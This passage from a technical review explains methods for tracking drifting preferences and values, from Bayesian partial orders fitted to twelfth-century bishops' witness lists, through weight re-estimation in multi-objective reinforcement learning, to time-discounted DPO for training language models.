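The learner will therefore be slow to detect that she has come to rank autonomy above safety, but quick to detect if she later stops. Suppose the relation has a 5 per cent chance of disappearing each month. Even after years of lists that fit the relation, the learner will start each month with a probability of at most 95 per cent that it still holds. One list of "privacy, safety, autonomy" lowers this to 59 per cent, and a second in the same month lowers it to 10 per cent. But if the learner starts the month with a probability of 5 per cent for a new relation, one list that fits it raises this to only 7 per cent.

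It would help to ask her a more direct question. If the learner asks her to rank only autonomy and safety, an answer that puts autonomy first favours the new ordering by 1.9 to 1, and five such answers give odds of about 25 to 1. Nicholls and colleagues could not ask questions and had only the existing lists, but transitivity let them use lists about some pairs as evidence about others. If bishop A precedes B in ten lists and B precedes C in another ten, the model infers that A probably ranks above C, even if the two never witnessed a document together. In the fitted orders, a chain of weakly supported relations often gives strong support to the relation between its two ends.

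### What the lists show about the bishops

The estimate of θ is close to 1, so the order in one year is strongly correlated with the order in the next. In a simpler version of the model, with one score per bishop, the estimate is 0.93. At that value, a bishop's score would move halfway back to the average in a little under ten years if nothing new happened to him. The estimated p is about 0.1.

The model can separate noise from change because the data contain about five lists a year. If clerks put two bishops in different orders within the same year, the model treats this as error or as the lack of a ranking between them. If one order prevails for several years and then the other does, the model treats this as a change in the ranking.

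Estimating how fast an order drifts requires a long record. The researchers refitted the model to twelve short periods, most of them five years long. The estimates of p hardly varied, but in most periods the estimate of θ stayed close to the uniform prior because the lists contained almost no information about it. A learner that has observed someone for only a few weeks will have the same problem. It may form a reasonable idea of how noisy her answers are, but its estimate of how fast her preferences drift will be mostly an assumption.

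Most of the movement in the lists followed seniority, though a bishop's diocese also affected his place. Nigel of Ely is one exception. He ranked high for a junior bishop in the 1130s, but his authority fell after his disgrace in 1139, so his overall status stayed fairly flat when seniority should have raised it. Two other bishops who fell into disgrace, Ranulf Flambard of Durham and Alexander of Lincoln, show no such fall in authority. Henry of Blois shared the top place with Roger of Salisbury until 1134 and then moved ahead of everyone. The researchers connect this with his brother Stephen becoming king in 1135. The change seems to begin slightly early, which could be a result of smoothing, since lists from Stephen's reign also affect the estimates for the years before it.

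The model also showed that the authority of the Norman bishops declined from the early twelfth century, which historians had not known. The decline is clearest in Avranches, Bayeux and Évreux, and no English diocese shows a similar trend. Royal scribes may have decided on principle to list Norman bishops lower, or the cause may have been political, because England and Normandy sometimes had different rulers. The lists would look the same either way, so we can't tell from them which explanation is right, just as a learner who sees a customer switch alarms can't tell whether her values or her beliefs have changed.

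Even separating the effect of seniority from that of personal authority required more than the data. When the researchers estimated the effect of each seniority rank without constraints, it declined with rank as expected, except that the estimate for the eleventh rank was too high. Several bishops with royal connections had spent years at that rank, and their personal authority inflated its estimated effect. The researchers then required the score to fall with each step down in seniority, a pattern that historians already believed in and the rest of the data supported.

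### Are the gaps real?

The estimated orders are shallow, typically with one or two groups of bishops in the middle and a few bishops above or below. Some historians suspected that the true hierarchy was deeper and that the bishops hadn't witnessed enough documents for it to show. This worry is reasonable because the model learns new relations slowly, and a relation it has not yet learned looks the same as one that doesn't exist.

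To test it, Nicholls and colleagues invented hierarchies that were complete or nearly complete rankings. They generated artificial lists from these hierarchies with p at 0.1, using a slightly reduced set of 59 bishops who appeared together in the same combinations as in the real lists. The model recovered the hierarchies well, so 371 lists would have been enough to show that the real hierarchy was complete, if it had been.

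Another test used lists generated from the orders the model had inferred from the real data. The model assigned a probability below one quarter to about 10 per cent of the true relations, so it misses some.

Both tests assume that clerks err in the way the model describes. When a list contains only two bishops and one ranks above the other, the model gives the wrong order the same probability whether they are next to each other in the hierarchy or at opposite ends. The researchers acknowledge this weakness. Real clerks probably confused bishops of similar rank more often. Two bishops whom the clerks often mixed up could then look unranked, which would make the estimated hierarchy too shallow.

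No number of lists can distinguish the absence of any hierarchy from a hierarchy with p equal to 1, because every list is equally likely in both cases. When the researchers generated artificial lists without any hierarchy, the model favoured pure noise because its prior gives little weight to an empty order. This is not a problem for the bishops, since the estimated p is low. It could be for the 153 people in the kidney study who were unstable on both measures. They may have had no ranking of the patients or have answered at random, and the prior would largely determine which explanation a model of this kind favoured. Allowing people to answer "I can't rank these" would provide evidence that complete lists cannot.

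### Would a simpler order do?

Nicholls and colleagues compared their model with two restricted kinds of partial order. A bucket order sorts the bishops into fully ranked tiers, with no ranking within a tier. A series-parallel order is built up from single bishops by repeatedly combining two groups, either placing one whole group above the other or leaving the two groups unranked against each other. A computer can count the linear extensions of both kinds quickly.

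In eleven of the twelve short periods, the data either favoured general partial orders or were neutral, but in 1118–1122 they mildly favoured the simpler orders. The evidence against the simpler orders was strongest for 1080–1084, where the program never visited a history made up of them. In the order for 1136, Simon of Worcester ranked above both Adelulf of Carlisle and Richard of Avranches, while Algar of Coutances ranked above Adelulf but was unranked against Richard and Simon. The simpler orders cannot represent this pattern, because no sequence of group combinations produces it.

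The restriction to series-parallel orders excludes a larger share of partial orders as the number of items grows. With three items, every partial order is series-parallel. With four, the restriction excludes 24 of the 219 possible orders. With 18, only about one order in a hundred billion remains. The restriction could therefore be more acceptable for a learner that tracks a handful of values than for a historian.

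The other comparison is with the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry from pairs to whole lists. Each item has one score, and each place in the list goes to one of the remaining items with probability proportional to the exponential of its score. Nicholls and colleagues fitted a version in which each bishop's score follows an autoregression over time. Its results for seniority and for the rise and fall of individual bishops were very similar to those of the partial-order model, although the estimated effect of seniority declined less smoothly. One score per bishop could therefore be enough to show whose authority rose or fell, but the partial order is needed to find which pairs the clerks had no rule for.

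For each of the twelve periods, the researchers left out one list at a time and measured how much probability each model gave it. The partial-order model did better in all twelve. In 1080–1084, it gave the missing list about 64 times as much probability on geometric average. But this test used a version of Plackett–Luce with fixed scores, and the researchers didn't compare the two changing models this way. The results therefore support partial orders as a description of a few years, but they don't show how much partial orders improve the tracking of change.

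### Limits of the method

The likelihood requires the number of linear extensions. A program can find it by removing each possible top item in turn, counting the linear extensions of the remaining items, and adding up the counts. For the old ordering of the three values, there are two linear extensions after removing privacy and one after removing autonomy, for a total of three. Counting linear extensions is #P-complete, so it is among the hardest of a large class of counting problems, and nobody knows a fast general method for it. Nicholls and colleagues put the practical limit of their approach at lists of about 20 bishops. The number of lists matters much less, because the work grows only in proportion to it.

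This limit would rarely affect a study of values. The psychological questionnaires discussed earlier use about ten values, and ten items have only 1,024 subsets, so the counting is quick. The thousands of hidden scores are a bigger problem. The researchers estimate that all the computations in their paper would take about two years if run one after another in a single process. Fewer scores might suffice, since reducing K from 11 to 2 cuts the number of hidden quantities from 13,453 to 2,446, and the resulting orders agree with the original ones on 95 per cent of pairs.

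The bigger limit for a system that has to act is that the analysis is retrospective. It uses smoothing rather than filtering, so the estimate for 1136 draws on lists from 1140 and 1150. The researchers would have to rerun the program for each new list. One of them, Alexis Muir-Watt, had earlier used particle filtering, which carries many guesses about the hidden state forward in time and keeps those that predict the new data well. The team now considers that approach unpromising, even with careful design. Methods that assume a complete ranking can update after every comparison, but they can't leave a pair unranked.

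Different hidden scores can also produce the same relations. Swapping two of the 11 columns in every year, or adding the same amount to all the bishops' scores in a given year, leaves every relation unchanged, so nobody can identify the third score with, say, closeness to the king. The researchers report only quantities that these changes don't affect, such as the relations themselves and each bishop's average score relative to the others. A learner that used this model for values should likewise rely on the ordering and not treat the scores as the person's reasons for it.

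### Faster methods since 2023

Members of the same group have since greatly reduced the computation needed to infer partial orders. In 2023 Jiang, Nicholls and Lee developed a method for series-parallel orders and applied it to all the witnesses, including laymen. Some of these orders included more than 200 people, and some lists had more than 50. In 2024 Jiang and Nicholls estimated the number of hidden scores from the data, and it was often far below half the number of items. They also allowed ties and errors in both directions. According to Nicholls and colleagues, both methods treat the order as fixed in time.

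Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Differentiable Bayesian Relaxation for Latent Partial-Order Inference*, soften the rule that every score must be higher. They pass a smooth approximation to the smallest gap between two items' scores through a logistic function, which gives a number between 0 and 1. In the earlier table, the strict rule adds a relation when autonomy's second score passes safety's score of 2. Under the soft rule, if the logistic function multiplies the gap by 5, the number is 0.38 when autonomy's second score is 1.9, 0.62 at 2.1 and 0.92 at 2.5. Small changes in the scores now always change the likelihood a little, so a program can calculate which way to move the scores instead of trying changes at random.

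The researchers tested this on 68 of the witness lists, covering 45 people. A program using the strict rule took 70 minutes. The soft version took 27 minutes with a similar sampling method and under 6 with a faster approximation. The 27-minute version's probabilities for individual relations differed from the strict program's by 0.05 on average. The method handled up to 100 items before memory ran out. It can infer relations that don't exist when an unranked pair happens to appear in only one order, which is a risk with any short record of a person's choices.

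To avoid counting linear extensions, they also changed the model of how a witness list arises, and assume that the clerk picks each name at random from the bishops who have nobody left above them. This changes what a list is evidence for. In the three-value example without errors, the old ordering now gives "autonomy, privacy, safety" half the time and each of its other two lists a quarter of the time. The new ordering gives each of its two lists half the time. "Privacy, autonomy, safety" now favours the new ordering by 2 to 1, while "autonomy, privacy, safety" is no evidence either way. Nobody knows which of the two models better describes how people list their values, so a learner's conclusions would depend partly on an arbitrary choice.

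Li, Nicholls and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Partial-Order Models for Ranking*, infer a separate partial order for each person or group, and a common order that these resemble. Each group's scores are a fraction of the common scores plus random variation. The groups all share one order when the fraction is 1 and have independent orders when it is 0. This model would suit a society whose members rank values differently. The researchers also propose an error model in which mistakes are rarer between items with very different scores, which addresses the weakness in how the clerks were treated. They report that newer software can count linear extensions for up to about 40 items.

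None of these four methods models change over time. The hierarchical model comes close, because its formula for a group's scores is much like the autoregression for a bishop's scores in the next year. But if we treated each month of a person's answers as a group, the model would relate January no more closely to February than to December, so it would not capture the gradual movement that makes tracking possible.

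### When the person announces the change

All of these methods treat a list as evidence that may be wrong. Logical approaches to preference revision instead begin with a statement that the learner accepts. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson adapted the theory of belief revision to preferences, and the computer scientist Jan Chomicki studied how to combine old and new preference relations in database searches. If the learner already ranks privacy above safety and the person says that autonomy now ranks above safety, the learner adds this relation without conflict. If she says that autonomy ranks above privacy, the learner must also place autonomy above safety, by transitivity. If she says that safety now ranks above privacy, the learner has to give up the old relation. One such statement achieves more than eight lists did, but the learner makes no allowance for error, so if she misspeaks, it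 adopts the mistake in full. A Bayesian learner could use such statements too, and it should give them much more weight than a list. A list forces her to put autonomy above or below safety even if she hasn't ranked them, whereas she would have little reason to announce a ranking she hadn't made.

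## Keeping the values fixed and re-estimating their weights

Nicholls and colleagues needed thousands of hidden scores because any relation among the bishops could change in any year. Researchers in reinforcement learning usually make the problem smaller by learning a vector reward, with one component per value, and a weight for how much each component counts. When preferences drift, they keep the components and re-estimate the weights, so a learner that follows three values has only three numbers to update. Training a system on vector rewards is called multi-objective reinforcement learning.

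### How a shift in weight reverses a choice

Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a driver who cares about efficiency and sustainability. She can take a short route through the congested city centre or a highway that takes slightly longer but uses much less fuel. Travel time determines a route's efficiency score, and fuel determines its sustainability score. Both are costs, so the scores are negative and closer to zero is better. Suppose there is also a back road, which is much slower than the highway and uses a little less fuel. The learner multiplies each of a route's scores by its weight and adds the results to get the route's total. The weights sum to 1.

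| Route | Efficiency | Sustainability | Total if efficiency has weight 0.6 | Total if efficiency has weight 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | −1.8 | −2.0 | −1.88 | −1.84 |
| Highway | −2.1 | −1.2 | −1.74 | −1.92 |
| Back road | −3.0 | −1.0 | −2.20 | −2.60 |

She takes the highway when her weight on efficiency is 0.6 and the city route when it is 0.8. The city route is 0.3 better than the highway on efficiency and 0.8 worse on sustainability. If w is the weight on efficiency, she takes the city route when 0.3w exceeds 0.8(1 − w), or when w is above 8/11, about 0.73. The routes take as long and use as much fuel as before, so the learner can keep everything it has learned about them and change only w.

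A learner can often keep its policies too. In 2005 Sriraam Natarajan and Prasad Tadepalli proposed storing the policies a learner finds for different weights. When the weights change, the learner starts from the stored policy that does best under the new weights and improves it if necessary. This saves work because a few policies can cover infinitely many weights. In the example, the back road is best when w is below 0.18, the highway is best from 0.18 to 0.73, and the city is best above that, so a drift from 0.3 to 0.6 requires no change in behaviour. But their method takes the weights as given, so it doesn't help a learner detect that a person's weights have changed.

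Weights are also not quite the same as a value ordering. In the original example, efficiency has twice the weight of sustainability, but the driver still takes the highway because a large saving in fuel makes up for a small loss of time. Someone who always put efficiency first would drive through the city. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues point out that the weights depend on the units too. Suppose the efficiency scores are in hours. If the learner switches to quarter-hours, the scores become four times as large. To predict the same choices, the learner has to lower the weight of efficiency from 2/3 to 1/3 and raise that of sustainability from 1/3 to 2/3. Sustainability now has the larger weight, although nothing about the driver has changed. Ranking values by their weights therefore makes sense only if the units stay the same.

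### Learning what serves each value, then the weights

A real learner has to find both the scores and the weights. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues treat these as two tasks. The first, value grounding, is to learn what counts as serving each value, which they assume people in a society largely agree on. The second is to learn how a particular person weighs the values. They call the result that person's value system, a ranking of outcomes that allows ties but no unranked pairs.

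For the first task, people compare two courses of action on one value at a time and say how much better one is. The researchers train a neural network on these answers, using the Bradley–Terry formula to express the size of each difference. A figure of 0.73 means that one option scores one point higher, not that people choose it 73 per cent of the time. They prove that if the comparisons connect all the options, directly or through a chain, a network that fits the answers perfectly recovers the true scores, except for a constant added to all of them, which doesn't affect any choice.

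The order of the options on each value may not be enough to find the weights, so the size of the differences between their scores matters too. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, show this with three options. A scores 1 on the first value and 0 on the second, B scores 0 and 1, and C lies between them on both. A person ranks A above B and B above C. If C scores 0.3 on both values, weights of 0.6 and 0.4 reproduce this ranking. If C scores 0.3 and 0.7, no weights do, although the options are in the same order on each value. In that paper, people say only which option is better on a value, so the researchers learn the scores and weights together, looking for scores that allow some set of weights to reproduce people's rankings.

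For the second task, the 2026 paper uses inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour. The program starts with arbitrary weights and calculates how often someone with those weights would take each action in each situation. It compares these frequencies with the real person's, adjusts the weights to reduce the difference, and repeats.

### What the tests found

The researchers tested this on simulated people whose weights they had chosen. In one environment, firefighters in a burning building balance professionalism against saving lives no matter what. Using learned scores, the program recovered all six sets of weights to within 0.002. The conditions were ideal because the program received each firefighter's exact policy, while a real learner would have only a sample of behaviour.

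The other environment is a network of 714 road segments from Shanghai, and the values are sustainability, comfort and efficiency. Roads that save time there also tend to save fuel, so the program could not always distinguish which of the two a driver cared about. One simulated driver had weights of 0 on sustainability, 0.33 on comfort and 0.67 on efficiency. The program's average estimates were 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45, yet they led to the same routes. The learned weights put the values in the right order for every driver with unequal weights, though for this driver the estimates for comfort and efficiency were only 0.04 apart. A learner that re-estimated the weights every month could report different ones each time for a driver who never changed.

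Asking people for their reasons could help. *Estimating Value Preferences in a Hybrid Participatory System* (Siebert, Liscio and colleagues, 2022) estimates people's value preferences from their choices and written reasons, giving priority to the reasons when the two conflict. For example, a driver might explain that she took the main road to save fuel, which her route alone would not show.

The 2025 paper uses real choices from an existing Swiss survey, in which 388 rail travellers each chose nine times between two connections. The researchers assumed that the travellers were guided by three values, which were saving time, saving money and comfort. They counted a connection as more comfortable if it had fewer changes and more frequent trains. When one connection was better on only one of these, which happened in 28 per cent of cases, the network estimated how comfortable each was.

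A single set of weights for everyone matched 80.7 per cent of choices, averaged over travellers, and put 99 per cent of the weight on comfort. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suspect that the network exploited the cases they had left open. It could also use price and travel time to score comfort. "Comfort" may therefore have come to mean whatever made people choose a connection. If so, its weight is a poor measure of how much they value comfort.

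With three groups of travellers, the figure rose to 84.5 per cent. About 262 people put nearly all the weight on comfort, 88 put 70 per cent on time, and 38 put 89 per cent on cost. Business travellers made up 23 per cent of the time group but only 9 per cent of the sample, and shoppers were twice as common in the cost group as overall. The program was not given the purpose of the trips, so this is some evidence that the groups are real. But each person answered about only one kind of trip. Someone who travels for work on Monday and shops on Saturday might belong to both the time and cost groups, and a learning algorithm could wrongly classify her weekly routine as a change in values.

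When the researchers dropped the requirement that the scores match the three values, a single function for all 388 people reproduced 96 per cent of choices. Either the network fitted accidental patterns in the data, or the travellers had more in common than the three groups suggest and the definitions of the values hid this.

*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) extends the grouping method to sequences of actions. Its system learns one policy that takes the weights as an input, so new weights can change the policy's behaviour without retraining. The simulated people compare courses of action that the current policy produces, which keeps the comparisons close to what the system would do.

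With 15 simulated firefighters, the learned groups matched 96.8 per cent of the preferences set aside for testing. A rival method, which learns a vector reward but doesn't form groups as it trains, matched 92.2 per cent. In a driving environment with 28 people and three values, the figures were 90.8 and 89.0 per cent. The system trained only with the weights of groups it had already found, so it might behave poorly if someone's weights drifted far from all of them. None of the three studies tested this, because nobody's weights changed in them.

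### A set of weights gives a partial order

When several sets of weights fit the evidence, the learner can keep all of them. Suppose the driver's choices are consistent with any weight on efficiency between 0.6 and 0.8. A cautious learner ranks one route above another only if it has the higher total under every weight in this range. Totals change linearly with the weight, so checking both ends is enough. In the table, the city and the highway have higher totals than the back road at both ends, but their order relative to each other reverses. The learner therefore has a partial order with two relations and one unranked pair. The possible weights act like the bishops' hidden scores, because a relation holds only if it holds under all of them.

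This pair is unranked because of what the learner doesn't know. If further choices narrow the range to between 0.6 and 0.7, the highway ranks above the city throughout that range, as it may have done for the driver all along. If the driver then makes no more trips and the learner allows for a drift of 0.02 a month in either direction, the range widens to between 0.56 and 0.74 after two months, and the pair is unranked again. A learner that expects drift therefore loses ordering relations when it stops receiving feedback.

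Even if a person has a definite ranking, more feedback of the same kind sometimes won't reveal all of it. In the Shanghai network, the true and estimated weights of the driver described above lead to the same routes, so watching her drive will never show which weights are hers. Yet the learned value system ranked about 5 per cent of random pairs of routes incorrectly. A learner that kept both sets of weights would leave most of those pairs unranked and would have to ask her about them directly.

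A learner can also make the opposite mistake. Suppose the driver cannot rank the city against the highway and splits her choices evenly. A learner that assumes she has exact weights will become certain that her weight on efficiency is 0.73, the value at which the two routes tie. One way to tell a tie from an inability to rank is to make the highway slightly faster. If the routes were tied, she should now choose the highway more often, but if she cannot rank them, a small improvement may make no difference. With noisy choices, the test would take many trips.

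### Dynamic Preference Inference: the agent's own priorities

*Learning What Matters Now* (Cao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) presents Dynamic Preference Inference, a method that lets the weights change. An agent repeatedly estimates how much each of its goals should count and acts on the estimate. The weights are the agent's own, and it infers them from its situation and rewards, without human feedback.

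In their simplest environment, an agent queues for food and can either wait or cut ahead. Waiting reduces its energy and cutting ahead reduces its morality, the two components of its reward. At each step, a neural network takes the last few states as input, including the agent's energy and the time left, and outputs a probability distribution over the weights. The agent draws several sets of weights from this distribution, keeps the set with the highest predicted weighted reward, and uses it to choose an action.

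The network learns from a rule that makes a set of weights more probable the higher the weighted reward it gives:

P(recent history | weights) ∝ exp(β × weighted reward),

where β sets how strongly rewards count as evidence. If β is 1 and the agent expects 3 points for energy and 1 for morality, the rule makes "only energy matters" e², or about 7.4, times as likely as "only morality matters". A prior that favours equal weights holds this back. The researchers also penalise weights that point in a different direction from the rewards, to stop the agent from caring about goals it cannot reach at the moment.

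This may suit an agent that has to cope with a changing environment, but it would be a poor way to learn a person's values. Prisoners still value freedom even though they can't have it. To track a person's weights, the learner would have to use her choices, rather than its own rewards, as evidence.

The main test was a maze in which deadlines, moving hazards and energy costs changed without warning. Success meant getting the food in the queue test or reaching the goal in the maze.

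| Method | Success in the queue | Success in the maze | Average return in the maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 17% | 0% | −223.6 |
| Fixed weights | 10% | 1% | 16.2 |
| Randomly changing weights | 11% | 0% | −23.7 |
| Hand-written schedule of weights | 10% | 0% | −3.7 |
| Policy given new weights after each event | 25% | 0% | 10.4 |
| Dynamic Preference Inference | 40% | 59% | 30.2 |

Cao and colleagues emphasise that their method's return in the maze was 191 per cent higher than that of the policy given new weights after each event. Fixed weights were a stronger baseline, and the method's return was 87 per cent higher than theirs. Three of the other methods did no better than random actions in the queue. The researchers describe another baseline, which uses event signals, time and energy to update its weights at every step, as a practical upper bound. Their own method beat it,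 so the baseline's weights cannot have been the best available.

The gains also don't show that the agent's values had to change. Reaching the goal is a fixed aim, so a perfectly trained agent that pursued only this aim with the same information would succeed at least as often. The changing weights probably made a good policy easier to learn. A person with fixed values may likewise wait patiently at first and push ahead when she is starving, because waiting now does her more harm.

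### Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment: new jurors for old ones

In *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, Freedman (2026) starts from human feedback and tracks a society's values. She wants to keep an AI system from preserving the values of the time when it was trained, without retraining it whenever values change.

Freedman's method begins with a large set of comparisons, each labelled with the annotator who made it. A program learns a small number of reward functions, called bases, and gives each annotator a weight on each base. The weighted sum of the bases is that annotator's reward model. When the system answers a question, a language model writes several candidate answers, a jury of these reward models ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner. Freedman mainly uses instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the answer with the fewest first places and transfers its votes to the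 next choice on each ranking. She chose it because language models often produce near-copies of the same answer, which would split the vote under simpler rules.

Later, a new group of people answers a small selection of the original questions. The program keeps the bases, fits only the new people's weights, and adds these people to the pool of possible jurors. Each person has to answer only a few questions. Freedman cites earlier work in which ten comparisons were enough to estimate a person's weights. But ten would be few if the questions were as hard as the hardest kidney comparisons, because about two of the ten answers would be misleading.

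The method doesn't re-estimate the weights of earlier participants, so it cannot show whether any individual changed. If the new group puts more weight on equality than the old one, society may have changed, or the researchers may have recruited a different kind of person. Asking some of the original participants again would help distinguish these explanations.

Freedman tested the method on simulated annotators from the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries, who differ in how they weigh six moral concerns: care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. Three quarters of the sixteenth-century annotators are traditionalists, with typical weights of 1.2 on authority and −1.0 on equality. In the twenty-first century, 70 per cent are progressives, with typical weights of −0.4 on authority and 1.2 on equality. Negative weights let one annotator oppose what another favours,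 which the value systems of Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues don't allow.

She compared instant-runoff voting with three other rules and found that both the rule and the make-up of the jury can substantially change which answer wins. In her demonstration each century supplies the same number of jurors, so jurors from the past hold a large share of the votes. She also analyses a jury drawn from a sliding window of recent rounds and derives a limit on how far it can lag behind current opinion. If such a jury takes equal numbers from three rounds in which 40, 40 and 60 per cent of people supported a proposal, only about 47 per cent of the jury supports it, and the proposal loses a majority vote even though most people now favour it. A shorter window would reduce the lag but leave fewer jurors, just as giving old comparisons less weight leaves a learner with less data.

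### When the list of values or their meanings change

All of these methods assume that the components stay valid. Suppose the driver has a weight of 2/3 on efficiency and buys an electric car, which uses little energy in slow traffic. The sustainability score of the city route rises from −2.0 to −1.0, and if the highway's score stays the same, she now prefers the city, by −1.53 to −1.80. A learner still using the old scores would wrongly estimate that her weight on efficiency had risen above 0.73. It would make the same error if she switched to the city because she had begun to count the land that highways take up as part of sustainability.

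Separate questions about each value can catch this. If she now answers differently when asked which route is more sustainable, the sustainability component is out of date. If her answers about each value are the same but she chooses a different route, the weights have probably changed. However, someone has to keep asking these questions, and few of the tests put them to real people. In the rail study, the researchers derived the answers from prices and timetables, and in Dynamic Preference Inference the components come from the environment. Freedman's bases don't correspond to named values, so nobody could easily answer a question about one of them.

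A value missing from the list causes a different problem. Suppose the driver becomes afraid of fast traffic and starts to avoid the highway. Choosing the city over the highway requires a weight on efficiency above 0.73, and choosing the back road over the highway requires a weight below 0.18. Since no weight fits both choices, a learner that allows for noise will settle on a compromise and treat at least one of them as a mistake. If she keeps making both choices, that is evidence that a value is missing.

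Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment might never detect a new concern, because later participants answer questions from the original set. Freedman imagines an AI system built in 1956 and aligned with the values of that time. If its bases also dated from 1956, new weights could only recombine the distinctions that people's answers had revealed then, and the questions would not have covered online privacy, for example. Her simulation doesn't test this, since the annotators from all three centuries weigh the same six concerns.

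Even if the list of values and their meanings stay fixed, a single set of weights may be too simple. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest letting the weights depend on the situation, as with a driver who generally puts efficiency first but favours sustainability in densely populated areas. A learner with one set of weights would infer that her preferences had drifted every time she drove into town, although she was following the same rule throughout.

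## Giving old comparisons less weight when training a language model

Re-estimating weights works only if the learner has components to reweight. Most language model developers have only a large file of comparisons, each recording which of two answers somebody preferred. If they collected it over several years, some labels may be out of date. The simplest remedy is to give old comparisons less weight during training.

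*Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) gives old comparisons less weight using a method called Non-Stationary DPO. It modifies direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular way of training a language model on comparisons without first fitting a reward model. Keswani and colleagues point out that DPO and reinforcement learning from human feedback share the weakness of assuming that preferences stay the same.

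### How DPO works

When developers train a model against a reward model, they usually add a penalty for straying from a reference policy, which is the model as it was before this stage of training. A constant τ sets the size of the penalty. For any reward function, there is then an exact formula for the best policy. Rafael Rafailov and colleagues, who introduced DPO, turned this formula around, so that it gives the reward for which a policy would be the best one:

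r(x, a) = τ log [π(a|x) / π_ref(a|x)] + a term that depends only on the prompt x.

Here π(a|x) is the probability that the policy gives answer a to prompt x, and π_ref(a|x) is the same probability for the reference policy. An answer has a high implicit reward if training has made it more likely. The Bradley–Terry model uses only differences between rewards, so the last term cancels. If someone preferred answer a to answer a′, the loss for that comparison is

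−log σ( τ log [π(a|x) / π_ref(a|x)] − τ log [π(a′|x) / π_ref(a′|x)] ),

where σ is the logistic function. DPO adds up the losses for all comparisons and adjusts the model to make the total as small as possible. Suppose τ is 1 and training has doubled the probability of the preferred answer and halved that of the other. The model then implies that people would make this choice 80 per cent of the time, and the loss is 0.22. Before training, the implied figure was 50 per cent and the loss was 0.69.

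### Adding a discount

DPO gives a comparison from three years ago the same weight as one from yesterday, and if they conflict, it treats the conflict as noise. Son and colleagues instead start from a Bradley–Terry model in which the reward also depends on the time t:

P(a over a′ at time t) = σ( r(x, a, t) − r(x, a′, t) ).

Statisticians use the same idea to estimate how rankings change, as in *Preference-Based Dynamic Ranking Structure Recognition* (2025). They typically estimate scores for every point in time, but Son and colleagues want only the reward at the present time, T. They fit this one reward to all the comparisons and multiply the DPO loss of each by

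γ^(T − t − 1),

where the discount γ is between 0 and 1. The newest comparisons, from time T − 1, count in full. If γ is 0.95, comparisons one step older count 95 per cent as much, and those 14 steps older count slightly less than half. As γ approaches 1, the method becomes ordinary DPO.

The method needs little more computation than DPO, but it requires a date for every comparison. The discount γ is meaningful only with a unit of time. A discount of 0.95 per month lowers the weight of old comparisons slowly, while 0.95 per day leaves a comparison with only 21 per cent of its weight after thirty days. Unlike Bayesian tracking, the method doesn't estimate when preferences changed or how uncertain the result is.

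*Overcoming State Inertia* (2025) applies a related idea within a single conversation. It varies how closely the model is kept to the reference policy from turn to turn, on the grounds that the reference is more reliable at some turns than at others.

### What the proof guarantees

Son and colleagues prove a limit on the method's regret, which is the expected reward of the best policy for present preferences minus that of the trained policy. They don't assume any particular pattern of drift. Preferences may change gradually or all at once, as long as the total change stays within a limit B_T:

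‖θ₂ − θ₁‖ + ‖θ₃ − θ₂‖ + … + ‖θ_T − θ_(T−1)‖ ≤ B_T.

Each θ is the list of d numbers that describes the best policy at one time, and the bars measure the distance between two such lists. If n is the number of comparisons, the regret is at most of the order of

d × √B_T × n^(−1/4),

leaving out logarithmic factors. With a fixed limit on drift, halving the bound takes 16 times as many comparisons. Standard methods for fixed rewards have bounds that shrink with n^(−1/2), so they need only four times as many.

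To get this result, the learner must set γ to 1 − √(B_T / (dT)), so it forgets faster when there is more drift. But this requires knowing B_T in advance, and nobody has such a figure for human values. The proof also requires some comparisons from every time step, and it covers only policies linear in a fixed set of features, which is a simplification of a language model.

Another limitation is that more data help only if the total drift, B_T, grows slowly. If a society's values keep changing at the same pace, B_T grows in proportion to the length of the record, and the bound stops shrinking. The proof is therefore more useful for a society that goes through occasional upheavals than for one whose values change constantly.

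### Tests with simulated drift

The first test used artificial preferences over 16 possible answers, with 20 comparisons at each of 100 time steps. The preferences stayed fixed for the first 33 steps, changed gradually over the next 33, and then stayed fixed again. The trained policy had to predict preferences at step 101. Non-Stationary DPO was right more than 80 per cent of the time for any γ between 0.5 and 0.97, and ordinary DPO did clearly worse. The formula from the proof gives a recommended γ of about 0.94 for this simulation.

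This tolerance may come partly from the long stable period at the end. With a γ of 0.9, comparisons from before that period have only 3 per cent of the total weight, and even with 0.97 they have about a third. If preferences had still been moving at step 100, the choice of γ would probably have mattered more.

The researchers also tried a sliding window, which drops every comparison older than a certain age. A 33-step window, which matches the stable period, eventually did about as well but needed more training. Longer windows did worse because they included conflicting preferences.

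In the other tests, the researchers trained Llama 2, a 2023 language model with seven billion parameters, on three sets of comparisons that they had altered to contain drift.

| Source of the comparisons | Simulated drift | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Survey questions on global issues | Gradual, from the answers of people in the US to those in Germany, Japan or Brazil | Over 60% correct, against about 55% for ordinary DPO |
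| UltraFeedback, a collection of prompts and answers | Sudden, from the labels of one reward model to those of another | Up to 20 points better than ordinary methods when the change was late and affected most labels |
| Prompts that test whether a model is harmless | Sudden or gradual, from a reward for helpfulness to a reward for safety | Over 10 points better than ordinary DPO when the drift was gradual |

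Non-Stationary DPO did about as well as ordinary DPO when there was no drift, or when drift changed no more than 70 per cent of the UltraFeedback labels. Adding the time step to each prompt, so that the model could learn how answers depend on the date, hardly helped.

In the UltraFeedback test, γ was 0.95 and the latest change came at step 81 of 100. Without a discount, the old labels would have 80 per cent of the weight. The discount cuts this to 35 per cent, so the new labels outweigh them. If the change had come at step 91, the old labels would still have 60 per cent of the weight after discounting, so the method would probably have learned the wrong preferences. The researchers didn't test a change that late.

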